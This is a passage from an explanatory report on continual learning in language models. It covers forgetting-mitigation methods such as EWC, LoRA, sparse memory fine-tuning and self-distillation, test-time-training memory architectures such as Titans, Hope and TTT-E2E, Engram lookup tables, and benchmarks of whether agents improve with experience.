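$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

- $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new material.
- $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $\theta_i^{*}$ its value before the new training.
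- $F_i$ is the weight's importance, which the developer estimates from how strongly small changes in it affect predictions on the old material (its Fisher information).
- $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

In the two-weight example, the importance of each weight is the square of its old input, so 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. The penalty then holds the first weight at 3 and leaves the second free to rise to 5. But suppose the old material had also depended a little on the second weight, giving it an importance of ¼. With $\lambda=5$ and half the squared error as the loss, training stops at a compromise:

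| Training | Weights | Old example (should be 3) | New example (should be 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new example | 3 and 1 | 3 | 4 |
| No penalty | 5 and 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Penalty, importance 1 and 0 | 3 and 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Penalty, importance 1 and ¼ | 3.4 and 2.6 | 3.4 | 6 |

In the last row, the model forgets less but learns only half of the new lesson. As a model accumulates knowledge, more of its weights become important, and a penalty strong enough to protect them all leaves the model little room to learn anything new. The developer also has to store every weight's old value and importance, which takes as much space as two more copies of the model.

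*Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. If $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights. With a *rank* of 16, meaning that $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the addition has only 160,000. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. While the adapter is active, though, it can still disrupt other abilities, and its small size limits how much the model can learn. Transformer describes LoRA as suitable for small updates but not for larger changes of skill.

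O'Neill and colleagues tested whether a penalty on overlap between adapters could prevent interference by making each new adapter act in different directions from the earlier ones. They used twenty facts, each with its own adapter. The penalty reduced the overlap, but accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 46.7% with it and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to show that it helped. The overlap was already tiny without the penalty, so it was probably not the main cause of the forgetting.

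### Changing only a few weights

Lin and colleagues tried to find the few weights that one piece of knowledge needs. They used a model with 1.3 billion weights in which a *memory layer* replaces one of the ordinary layers. The memory layer is a table of a million slots, each holding 1,024 trainable numbers. For each token, the model looks up the slots that match best, 32 for each of four heads, and ignores the rest. (Other designs with built-in memory also update themselves while the model reads.)

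Training every slot that a new fact touches still causes severe forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore gave each slot a score:

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\text{lookups of slot } i \text{ in this batch}}{\text{all lookups in this batch}}\times\ln\frac{1001}{n_i+1}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of batches, out of 1,000 of ordinary pretraining text, in which the model used the slot. The logarithm is zero for a slot used in all 1,000 batches, so that slot doesn't change, and 4.6 for a slot used in only nine. At each step, training updates only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

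The model then learned 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, one at a time, with paraphrases of a single fact filling each batch. Lin and colleagues measured forgetting on a different set, NaturalQuestions:

| Method | Fall in the NaturalQuestions score |
|---|---|
| Training all weights | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. It also did better when the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages. Part of its advantage came from a simpler rule for adjusting the weights, which helped only the sparse method, but the sparse method still forgot less when all three used the same rule.

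Few existing models have a memory layer, so *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already pretrained models. It reports minimal forgetting in settings where full fine-tuning learned little and badly damaged mathematical reasoning.

Other work from late 2026 protects ordinary models from forgetting. Any weight matrix can be broken down into separate directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix acts along each. Subspace Tuning, the method in *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), trains only the weakest directions. Protecting up to 99% of all directions improved retention while the model still learned the new task well, and forgetting almost disappeared in the largest models. By contrast, the adapter experiment by O'Neill and colleagues separated the updates from one another but did not protect the directions that the pretrained model relied on most.

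*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to the output embeddings, the lists of numbers, one per token in the vocabulary, that a model uses to calculate each token's probability. Each training step raises the probability of the correct token and lowers the others slightly. If a model trains on Korean text, the tokens for many English words never appear as the correct answer, so their embeddings only get updates that lower their probability. The gradients behind these updates are tiny, but Adam, the usual rule for adjusting weights, scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, which turns them into full-sized changes. Correcting this removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven setups, and combining the correction with replay removed about 80% in the Korean case. The correction has to happen during training, since repairing the embeddings afterwards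 recovered less than 5%.

### Learning from the model's own outputs

The choice of training text also matters. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates given answers. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. When models scored the same on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while the fine-tuned models lost much more. In mathematics, even small gains from fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in earlier abilities.

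The researchers found that they could predict the amount of forgetting from how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task. They measured this as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's probabilities, $\pi_0$, and the trained model's, $\pi$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the original model prefers A. Reinforcement learning rewards both, so it might raise both in proportion. If the people who wrote the training examples happened to choose B, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to abandon A:

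| Model | Answer A | Answer B | Wrong answers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0 |
| Both correct answers raised | 83% | 14% | 3% | 0.46 |
| Trained to imitate B | 1% | 96% | 3% | 2.92 |

Both trained models are right 97% of the time, but one has diverged over six times as far from the original model. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits, and 71% in language models.

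In the digit experiment, a network fine-tuned on the set of correct labels closest to the original model's own answers forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Training on examples that resemble what the model would have produced anyway seems to reduce forgetting, with or without reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning needs a verifier, however, and it can't teach a model the name of a town that the model never guesses. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, try to get the same protection from expert examples:

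1. The model reads a question and writes its own answer.
2. A copy of the model reads the same question along with an expert's answer. It calculates how probable each token of the first model's answer would be, given that extra information.
3. Training shifts the model's probabilities towards those of the copy.

The copy works as a teacher because models learn well from examples in their context. On a tool-use task, the original 7-billion-weight model solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them when it could consult an expert's answer. Its reasoning was sound in 50 of the cases where it had an expert's answer, so it wasn't simply copying that answer.

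A single model then learned three skills in succession (science questions, tool use and medical reasoning) and kept each one while learning the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, it began losing each skill as soon as training moved on. The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters of 2025, which had happened after its training data ended. The scores are percentages:

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
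|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| No training, with the right article in context | 91 | 100 |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid that year. Self-distillation does impressively, almost as well as having the article at hand, but the last row also shows how well external memory works when the search always finds the right document.

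Self-distillation uses about 2.5 times as much compute as fine-tuning and takes about four times as long. It depends on how well the model learns from context, so it did worse than fine-tuning at 3 billion weights but beat it by 4 points at 7 billion and by 7 points at 14 billion. The trained model sometimes begins an answer with "Based on the text..." when there is no text. The model still loses some earlier abilities, and the method had difficulty with larger changes, such as turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons first.

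O'Neill and colleagues got a less favourable result from a similar method. After learning twenty facts, their model correctly answered 46% of questions about the earlier ones when trained by ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples, 27% to 31% when it had learned from its own answers, and 13% when it had learned from answers the teacher wrote. Their main model had only 4 billion weights, which may have made it a weak teacher. That is probably not the whole explanation, because it answered most of the questions acceptably with the fact in its prompt. The invented facts also contradicted what the model had already learned, which may have made the right answers unlikely to appear in its own attempts.

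### Letting models write the training material

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own varied training examples. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. A copy of the model trains on that list using LoRA, then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The original model learns to write more lists like the ones that produced the best copies.

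This raised the share of correct answers from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the lists worked better as training text than ones written by the much stronger GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, SEAL chose how to vary the examples in a visual puzzle and how to train on them. It succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it was trained to make these choices. The test used only eight puzzles, with five tries each, and the researchers had picked ones that training on varied examples could solve.

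SEAL takes a lot of compute because judging each list requires a separate training run. Its reward depends only on questions about the new passage, so it doesn't penalize forgetting older knowledge.

Yang's Stanford thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), starts from the same difficulty, that models learn very inefficiently from small collections of specialised text. Its method, EntiGraph, uses a language model to list the people, places and ideas in a document and then write new text about how they relate to one another. A document that mentions 20 of them contains 190 pairs, so even a short text can produce a lot of varied material. Another chapter applies the idea to pretraining, where a model expands a fixed stock of human text without help from a stronger model. The model may invent relationships the document doesn't support, and a model trained on the new text would then learn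 them as facts. Repeatedly training a model on its own text can also degrade it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes this from forgetting because it is caused by the recycled data rather than by interference between tasks.

Varied material may also protect what a model learned earlier. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact, then ten more, and tested it on the first. They varied separately how they taught the first fact and how they taught the later ones:

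| How the model learned the first fact | Later facts taught by repetition | Later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| By repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| With varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model could still use the first fact depended almost entirely on how it had learned the later ones. This may be because training on one repeated sentence changes the weights more than the same number of steps spread over different sentences, and larger changes cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues didn't control for the size of the weight changes, so it isn't clear how much the variety itself contributed.

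### Editing weights directly

In late 2026 several groups tried a different approach: having a strong model inspect the weights and rewrite some of them. Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra access to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that kept repeating its reasoning until it ran out of room. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), Astra found the cause in two layers and changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

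The edit removed a fault that had been hiding abilities the model already had. The MIT group achieved no significant improvement on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck in loops, because that model's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single cause to remove. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) fixed the same looping without a frontier model. It used ordinary gradient descent to find a different fix, which took nine minutes on one chip and changed 4,096 weights.

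In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), a coding agent, Claude Code, added new weights to a small model behind gates that stay at exactly zero unless a particular kind of input appears. The model therefore computes the same results as before on unrelated text, which avoids interference. The agent used this method to write an addition circuit that was always right on numbers of up to 30 digits. The method suits skills with an exact procedure and a recognisable trigger, so it does not suit a skill like tact with customers.

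In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights edited itself, and the edits from two sessions significantly improved its results on 490 new problems. Every session started from the original weights, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether such edits can build on one another.

### Thousands of updates

The longest series of updates in these experiments with language models was Lin and colleagues' 1,824 Wikipedia passages, with one training step for each. O'Neill and colleagues wrote twenty facts into a model, and the model in the self-distillation study learned three skills. Even tiny losses add up over longer series. If each update preserved 99.9% of what the model knew, about 37% would remain after 1,000 updates, and less than 3% after a year of ten updates a day.

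*In-Cell Learning* (2026) measured a limit of this kind in a method that keeps each weight within the range that rounds to the same stored value. After four updates, the model retained 31% of its recall on the first task. The room for new learning shrank by a constant factor with each update, and about twelve updates would use up 90% of it. Methods that move the weights freely have no such fixed limit, but nobody has measured how much models updated this way can hold over years of work.

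A model that learns on the job also has to choose what is worth learning. Lin and colleagues' score is used to select where to store a fact, and SEAL selects how to phrase it, but in both cases people chose the material. An agent that chose its own material could misdiagnose a failing test and train on the wrong explanation. Transformer points out that if a model updated its weights after every piece of user feedback, malicious users could easily make it racist, and well-meaning ones would probably make it forget its original training.

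Giving each user a separate set of weights would limit the damage from an update to that user and keep private information separate. Full copies are impractical for a popular service, since Llama 3 70B takes up about 141 GB, but adapters are much smaller. A rank-16 adapter for all of that model's attention and feedforward matrices contains about 207 million numbers, or 0.41 GB. The KV cache needs that much memory for about 1,300 tokens, so an adapter takes far less space than a long context. A million users would need about 410 terabytes. When the chips serve 100 users at once, they have to read 41 GB of adapters for each token in addition to the 141 GB of shared weights. The larger problem may come when the developer releases a new base model, because an adapter works only with the weights it was trained on, so every user's adapter would have to be retrained. What one user's adapter learns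 also doesn't help other users.

Removing something a model has learned is easy only if it sits in its own adapter. Once training has merged it into the main weights, the reliable way to remove it is to return to an earlier version and repeat all the later training without it. Forgetting a fact doesn't fully erase it either. O'Neill and colleagues studied 54 cases in which a model failed every question about a fact it had learned. Typically, 69% of the rise in the original statement's probability remained, and most of the wrong answers contained something from a later fact. They didn't show that anyone could recover the forgotten facts, but they cite research on fact editing in which blocking less than 10% of the edited weights reversed over 70% of the edits. A developer who tests a model only by asking it questions could therefore conclude that a customer's data is gone when much of it remains.

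## Can memory be built into the architecture?

Developers can also design a network in which some of the weights change as it reads, so that it learns without a separate training run. These designs compress a long text into a fixed-size memory, and one of them predicts text slightly better than full attention in models of up to 3 billion weights. They are much worse than full attention at recalling exact details, and what they learn normally disappears when the text ends. Other designs add large lookup tables, which let the model hold more knowledge from pretraining but don't by themselves learn after deployment.

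### A layer that trains while it reads

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) introduced *test-time training layers*, in which the memory is itself a small model. For each token, the layer computes a key and a value, as attention does. Instead of storing them, it trains the small model to produce the value when given the key. One update goes like this:

1. The small model, with its current weights $W_{t-1}$, predicts a value from the key $k_t$.
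2. The layer measures the squared error, $\ell_t = \lVert g(k_t; W_{t-1}) - v_t\rVert^2$, where $g$ is the small model and $v_t$ the actual value.
3. It adjusts the weights to reduce the error, $W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

The layer reads from this memory by running a query through the small model. Training beforehand determines how the layer computes keys, values and queries, and this method doesn't change while the layer reads.

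Suppose the small model has just two weights, both starting at 0. It multiplies each by one of the two numbers in the key and adds the results. The first token has the key (1, 0) and the value 3. With $\eta=\tfrac12$, the weights become 3 and 0, and the key now gives 3. The second token has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 5. The model predicts 1.8 instead of 5, so the update changes the weights to 4.92 and 2.56.

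| Memory | First key (should give 3) | Second key (should give 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | 4.92 | 5 |
| Linear attention | 6 | 6.8 |

The second update has damaged the first memory, much as training on a new example damaged an old one in the previous section. Linear attention does worse here because it adds each pair without checking what the memory already returns for that key. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) explain in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* that linear attention is the special case of these updates in which every gradient is calculated at the starting weights. A KV cache would keep both pairs separate, but it grows with every token, while the small model stays the same size.

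### Surprise and gradual forgetting

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added two refinements to this kind of layer at Google Research. The memory $M$ changes according to

$$S_t = -\theta_t G_t + \eta_t S_{t-1},\qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1} + S_t$$

$G_t$ is the gradient of the memory's error on the current token. It measures surprise, since it is large when the memory predicts badly. $S_t$ carries some of the earlier surprise forward, which should help the layer remember what follows an unexpected event. $\alpha_t$ is the fraction of the old memory that fades at each step. The layer computes $\alpha_t$, $\eta_t$ and $\theta_t$ from the current token, so it can keep nearly everything during one passage and clear the memory when the subject changes.

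Forgetting has to be very slow for a memory to last. If $\alpha_t$ were always 0.001, about 37% of a memory would remain after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% after 10,000. Some forgetting still helps because it makes room. Without any, accuracy on a long-context test fell from 92.7% to 85.6%.

Titans combines this memory with ordinary attention over a limited stretch of text. The version that did best on long texts processes the text one segment at a time, retrieves related material from the memory and places it in front of the segment, so attention can use both.

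The models had 170 to 760 million weights and trained on up to 30 billion tokens. At the largest size, the best versions averaged 52.5% on common-sense reasoning tests, compared with 48.6% for a standard Transformer (a model with full attention) and 51.4% for the best competing hybrid. In one test that required finding a detail in 16,000 tokens, the segment version scored 95.2%, while Mamba 2 and DeltaNet, two designs with simpler fixed-size memories, scored zero. Behrouz and colleagues also report that Titans works on texts of more than 2 million tokens. On BABILong, which scatters the facts needed to answer a question through a very long document, a small Titans model fine-tuned for the benchmark beat GPT-4, which they had not fine-tuned.

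Surprise is also an imperfect measure of importance. *On Memory* (2025) tried Titans-style memory in models that predict the next image in a sequence. The models with this memory did worse than the baseline on most measures of image quality, although they had a lower error in their internal representation. One explanation in the paper is that the memory keeps novel information, while the next image depends mostly on recent information.

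### Parts that update at different rates

In an ordinary Transformer, the cache changes with every token and the weights never change. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) treats these as two extremes and adds parts that update at rates in between. It replaces each feedforward block, which processes tokens one at a time and holds much of the model's knowledge, with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. For example, blocks that update every 512, 4,096 and 32,768 tokens would change 195, 24 and 3 times over a text of 100,000 tokens. If a fast block overwrites something useful, a slower one may still hold it.

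Their model, Hope, puts such a chain after a modified Titans layer that also learns to adjust how it computes its own keys, values and step sizes. With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, Hope averaged 58.0% on common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a Transformer.

The researchers also converted Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights by giving their feedforward blocks different update rates and training them on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models learned new categories of text, such as types of bank enquiry, better than the original models did from context or with elastic weight consolidation, the penalty method described earlier. In another experiment, models learned Manchu and Kalamang one after the other and then translated from both into English. The ordinary model did much worse than when it learned each language separately.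 Hope, with three additional levels of memory, almost matched the ordinary model's results for the languages learned separately. This is the most direct evidence here that different update rates can reduce forgetting, although the sequence was only two languages long.

Hope's most striking result is on BABILong, where it performed well up to 10 million tokens. In the same test, Titans declined quickly after 1 million, well before the 2 million its own paper had reported. Behrouz and colleagues point out that all the small models, including Hope, can do much worse without fine-tuning on the task. Fine-tuning probably teaches a model what kind of fact to keep, so it can discard nearly all of the text. An assistant reading a company's email wouldn't know in advance which facts someone will ask about later.

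### Starting weights trained for later updates

Tandon and colleagues changed what the model learns while reading. In Titans, each memory layer practises reproducing values from keys, which is only indirectly related to predicting text. In their method, TTT-E2E, the model practises predicting the next token, just as in pretraining. It reads the text in batches of about 1,000 tokens, with attention limited to the last 8,000. After each batch, it calculates its average error and adjusts the feedforward layers in the last quarter of its blocks. Each of those blocks also has a second feedforward layer that stays fixed, to protect knowledge from pretraining. (Test-Time Self-Play also changes weights for one input, but by practising on problems it has written.)

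The other difference is in how the researchers obtain the starting weights, $W_0$. Ordinary pretraining looks for weights that predict well as they are. TTT-E2E looks for weights that predict well after the updates. With one update per token, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(W_0)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

where $\ell_t$ is the error on token $t$ and $W_{t-1}$ the weights after all earlier updates. Training therefore has to work out how a change in $W_0$ would alter every later update. This matters a great deal. In a toy model without attention, updating ordinary starting weights helped only slightly, while updating weights trained this way brought the model close to full attention.

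The researchers trained models with 125 million to 3 billion weights and compared TTT-E2E with six other methods, including full attention, Mamba 2 and an earlier kind of test-time training. At 3 billion weights, TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention at every length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, while Mamba 2 fell further behind on longer texts. TTT-E2E also processed a 128,000-token input 2.7 times as fast as full attention.

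Not all of this advantage comes from memory. TTT-E2E is already ahead in the first 1,000 tokens, before it has updated its weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because its starting weights only have to suit the next batch, whereas fixed weights have to suit the whole text. Near the end of a long text, where memory should matter most, the two methods are almost level, which is still impressive for a model that attends to only the last 8,000 tokens.

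The main drawback is that training takes 3.4 times as long as with full attention at 8,000 tokens, the length the researchers used for pretraining. They think developers could avoid most of the extra time by starting from an ordinary pretrained model, but they left that for later work.

### What compression loses

Tandon and colleagues also hid a string in a text of 128,000 tokens and asked their 3-billion-weight models to retrieve it. The scores are percentages:

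| Model | Pass key | Number | Long random identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 99 | 86 | 64 |
| Full attention in one layer out of six | 21 | 29 | 6 |
| Attention to the last 8,000 tokens only | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| TTT-E2E | 6 | 5 | 3 |

If the string is equally likely to be anywhere, it falls within the last 8,000 tokens about 6% of the time. TTT-E2E therefore seems to have found the string only when it was still within the range of ordinary attention, with no measurable benefit from the updated weights.

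Average loss barely reflects this weakness. Suppose a text of 128,000 tokens contains 20 that the model can predict only by recalling an earlier detail, such as the account number for a payment. If forgetting the detail adds 5 nats to the loss on each of those tokens, the average loss rises by less than 0.001, which Tandon and colleagues treat as too small to be significant.

A shortage of space probably isn't the cause. In the version with 760 million weights, 88 million change during reading. At 2 bytes each, these take up 176 MB, several hundred times the size of the text stored as token numbers. The updates are designed to improve prediction in general, and a random string unrelated to the surrounding text contributes little to that. Tandon and colleagues accept this trade-off because their goal was to improve prediction without recalling every detail.

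Hope has the same problem, though less severely. When the models had to find a particular entry among several similar ones in a 16,000-token text, Hope scored 14.8%, Titans 8.2% and a Transformer 61.4%. A version of Hope that kept full attention scored 60.8%, so the extra memory can work alongside attention without much loss of recall, but that version no longer has a fixed memory size. Another option is to keep the exact text in external memory and search it when a detail matters.

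### Tables of stored knowledge

Lookup tables address a different limitation, which is that adding weights to store more knowledge normally increases the computation needed for every token. The memory layers described in the previous section avoid this because the model looks up only a few rows of a huge table for each token. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) reduced the computation needed to find those rows by splitting each key into two halves. A thousand first halves and a thousand second halves combine into a million keys, but the model compares its query with only 2,000 halves.

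*Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) extended this to 128 billion memory weights, with base models of up to 8 billion weights. Models with the improved memory layers outperformed ordinary models with more than twice the computing budget, and the gains were largest on factual tasks.

DeepSeek's Engram (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*) uses the last two or three tokens to calculate which rows of a memory table to read, so it doesn't need to search. When the text reaches "Alexander the Great", the model fetches the rows for that phrase. Different phrases can share a row, so the model reads several rows for each phrase and compares the result with the context. If the two don't fit, it gives the result little weight.

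The researchers compared Engram with a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its feedforward blocks, or experts, for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion weights, used 3.8 billion of them per token and trained on 262 billion tokens. Engram had fewer experts and a table of 5.7 billion weights. A larger version of Engram had a table of 18.5 billion weights.

| Test | Mixture of experts | Engram, 27B | Engram, 40B |
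|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

Surprisingly, a table of phrases helped more with reasoning than with exam knowledge. Cheng and colleagues think that with the table, the early layers no longer have to piece together familiar names and phrases, which leaves more layers for everything else. Engram's fifth layer most resembled about the twelfth layer of the baseline. Engram was also better at finding several details in a 32,000-token text, scoring 97.0% compared with the baseline's 84.2%.

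With the table switched off, Engram kept 29% of its original score on TriviaQA, a trivia test, but 93% on a reading test where the answers were in the text. This suggests that the table held much of its factual knowledge, although removing part of a trained network can also disrupt the rest.

In a separate experiment, loss fell steadily as the researchers enlarged the table from about 258,000 to 10 million slots. The gain from adding this one resource was predictable, but the experiment covered only a 39-fold range, and a scaling regime requires several orders of magnitude. Larger tables should be practical, because the software can identify the rows it needs as soon as it has the tokens and fetch them early from cheaper memory. A table of 100 billion weights slowed the models by less than 3%.

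None of this lets a model learn while in use. If a company appoints a new chief executive, the model can read the news in its context, but the table still contains what pretraining put there until someone trains its rows again. Sparse memory fine-tuning does this for memory layers, though like any such training, it risks causing the model to forget.

### From one long text to months of work

The self-updating designs have much less evidence at scale than the lookup tables:

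| Design | Largest model | Training tokens | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titans | 760 million weights | 30 billion | over 2 million tokens, after fine-tuning |
| Hope, trained from scratch | 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 10 million tokens, after fine-tuning |
| TTT-E2E | 3 billion | 164 billion | 128,000 tokens |
| Engram | 39.5 billion | 262 billion | 32,000 tokens |

The largest TTT-E2E model took about $3\times10^{21}$ operations to train by the usual $6ND$ formula, 200 times fewer than Chinchilla. Tandon and colleagues expect the method to keep pace with full attention in much larger training runs, but its advantage shrank slightly as their models grew. Developers have tested simpler fixed-size memories at larger scale. Tandon and colleagues cite tests of Mamba 2 in the Nemotron-H model and of Gated DeltaNet in Kimi Linear. Those tests make fixed-size memory in general more credible,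 but they don't show that the more elaborate updates of Titans, Hope or TTT-E2E would work as well at that scale.

Continual learning requires knowledge that lasts beyond a single text, so even a perfect memory for one long text would not qualify. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz et al.) classifies test-time training as a form of in-context learning because the knowledge it acquires is lost when the context is gone. TTT-E2E likewise starts each new text from the same weights.

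A provider could save the changed weights at the end of each session and load them at the start of the next. For the 760-million-weight model, this would require 176 MB of storage per user. But training prepares the starting weights for only about 128 updates, roughly one per 1,000 tokens in a text of 128,000 tokens. Six months of office work, estimated earlier at 13 million tokens, would require around 13,000 updates. The fixed feedforward layers would still protect what the model learned in pretraining, but they would not keep later updates from overwriting what it learned in earlier months, and the design has no comparable safeguard that would.

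## Do agents improve with experience?

An agent that keeps notes or changed weights between sessions doesn't necessarily get better at its work. Tests of "long-horizon" ability often don't measure whether it does, because the term covers three different things. An agent that prepares a company's annual accounts without going off course has finished a long task. If its second draft is better than its first, it has improved during the task. It has learned something lasting only if it does next year's accounts better because it did this year's. Agents show some lasting learning, but in one careful test the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement, and memory sometimes made agents worse.

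### Finishing a long task

The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, which rates tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take skilled people. METR fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon may take much less than 12 hours to complete a task of that length.

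Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR said its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust, so in early September the Mythos figure was still the latest usable estimate.

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because few of its current tasks are hard enough to show where the best models start to fail. In January METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only from 14 to 31. In March METR (2026) explained that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

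The agent starts each task afresh, so even a very long horizon can't show whether one task helped with the next.

### Improving during a task

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how an agent's score rises as it keeps working on one problem. The study used 71 tasks from two benchmarks. AutoLab's tasks include speeding up code for graphics chips and developing models, while EdgeBench's range from formal mathematics to games and software engineering. At each checkpoint, the researchers recorded the best verified score so far.

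They fitted a logistic power law to the average score in each category of task. If $q$ is the score as a fraction of the maximum, $q_0$ its value at the first checkpoint $t_0$, and $t$ the time spent, then

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{\kappa}$$

The exponent $\kappa$ sets how fast the model improves. If two models both score 20% after two hours, one with $\kappa=0.25$ reaches 28% after twelve hours and one with $\kappa=0.75$ reaches 49%. Something like this happened in formal mathematics, where Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started at similar scores and then diverged.

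Zheng and colleagues estimated each model's starting score and exponent from its results on 29 other benchmarks, using weights fitted to the early part of the runs. For EdgeBench, they used the first eight hours for fitting and predicted the scores at ten and twelve hours. Across both benchmarks, the curves' typical error was 2.31 points, about a quarter less than the 3.10 points from assuming that scores would stop rising. The data cover only a five- or sixfold range of time, far short of a scaling regime. Each category also has only four or five models, so the link between particular benchmarks and later progress is tentative.

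The curves can never fall because they track the best score so far. An agent that made unrelated attempts and kept the best one would also produce a rising curve without learning anything from its failures.

Between the first and last intervals, the average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9, but the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% to 48%, which suggests stopping some runs early. At each checkpoint, the researchers' rule forecasts the gain from the next interval and from the whole remaining budget, subtracts a penalty for the computing each would use, and continues if either result is positive. Suppose the penalty is one point for each tenth of the budget, and 40% of the budget is left. If the next 20% is forecast to add one point and the full 40% to add six, the net values are −1 and +2, so the agent continues for one interval and checks again.

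In replays of recorded runs, the rule cut the time used by 32.8% on AutoLab for a 2.4% lower score, and by 30.9% on EdgeBench for a 3.3% lower score. At a 30% time saving on AutoLab, the rule kept 97.3% of the score, compared with 89.9% for a fixed cutoff. Outsiders can't check the AutoLab results because the individual runs are not yet public.

### Doing later tasks better

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six sequences of related problems: fixing bugs, mapping radio transmitters, querying a database, estimating survival from a disease, playing poker and forecasting sales. Each sequence has a hidden pattern that the model can't know from pretraining but can discover as it works.

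In the database sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of those 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that remembers where to find the reviews needs fewer queries on later questions.

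A rising score isn't enough to show learning, since the later questions might be easier. The researchers therefore also run the same system on every problem without any memory of the others. The *gain* is the average reward with memory, $\bar r_{\text{mem}}$, minus the average without it, $\bar r_0$. To compare different sequences, they divide it by the largest gain the system could have made:

$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{\bar r_{\text{mem}}-\bar r_0}{r_{\max}-\bar r_0}$$

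Here $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average reward, which is 1 for the database. Suppose two agents answer every question correctly:

| Agent | Queries without memory | Queries with memory | Reward without memory | Reward with memory | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% |
| Weaker | 12 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 50% |

The strong agent is the better choice for the job, but only the weaker one has learned from experience. A benchmark that reported only the reward would not show which agent had learned.

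Gain can also be misleading, because a system that does very badly without memory has more room to improve. In the disease sequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of the twelve systems but the lowest reward. Asawa and colleagues therefore report both measures.

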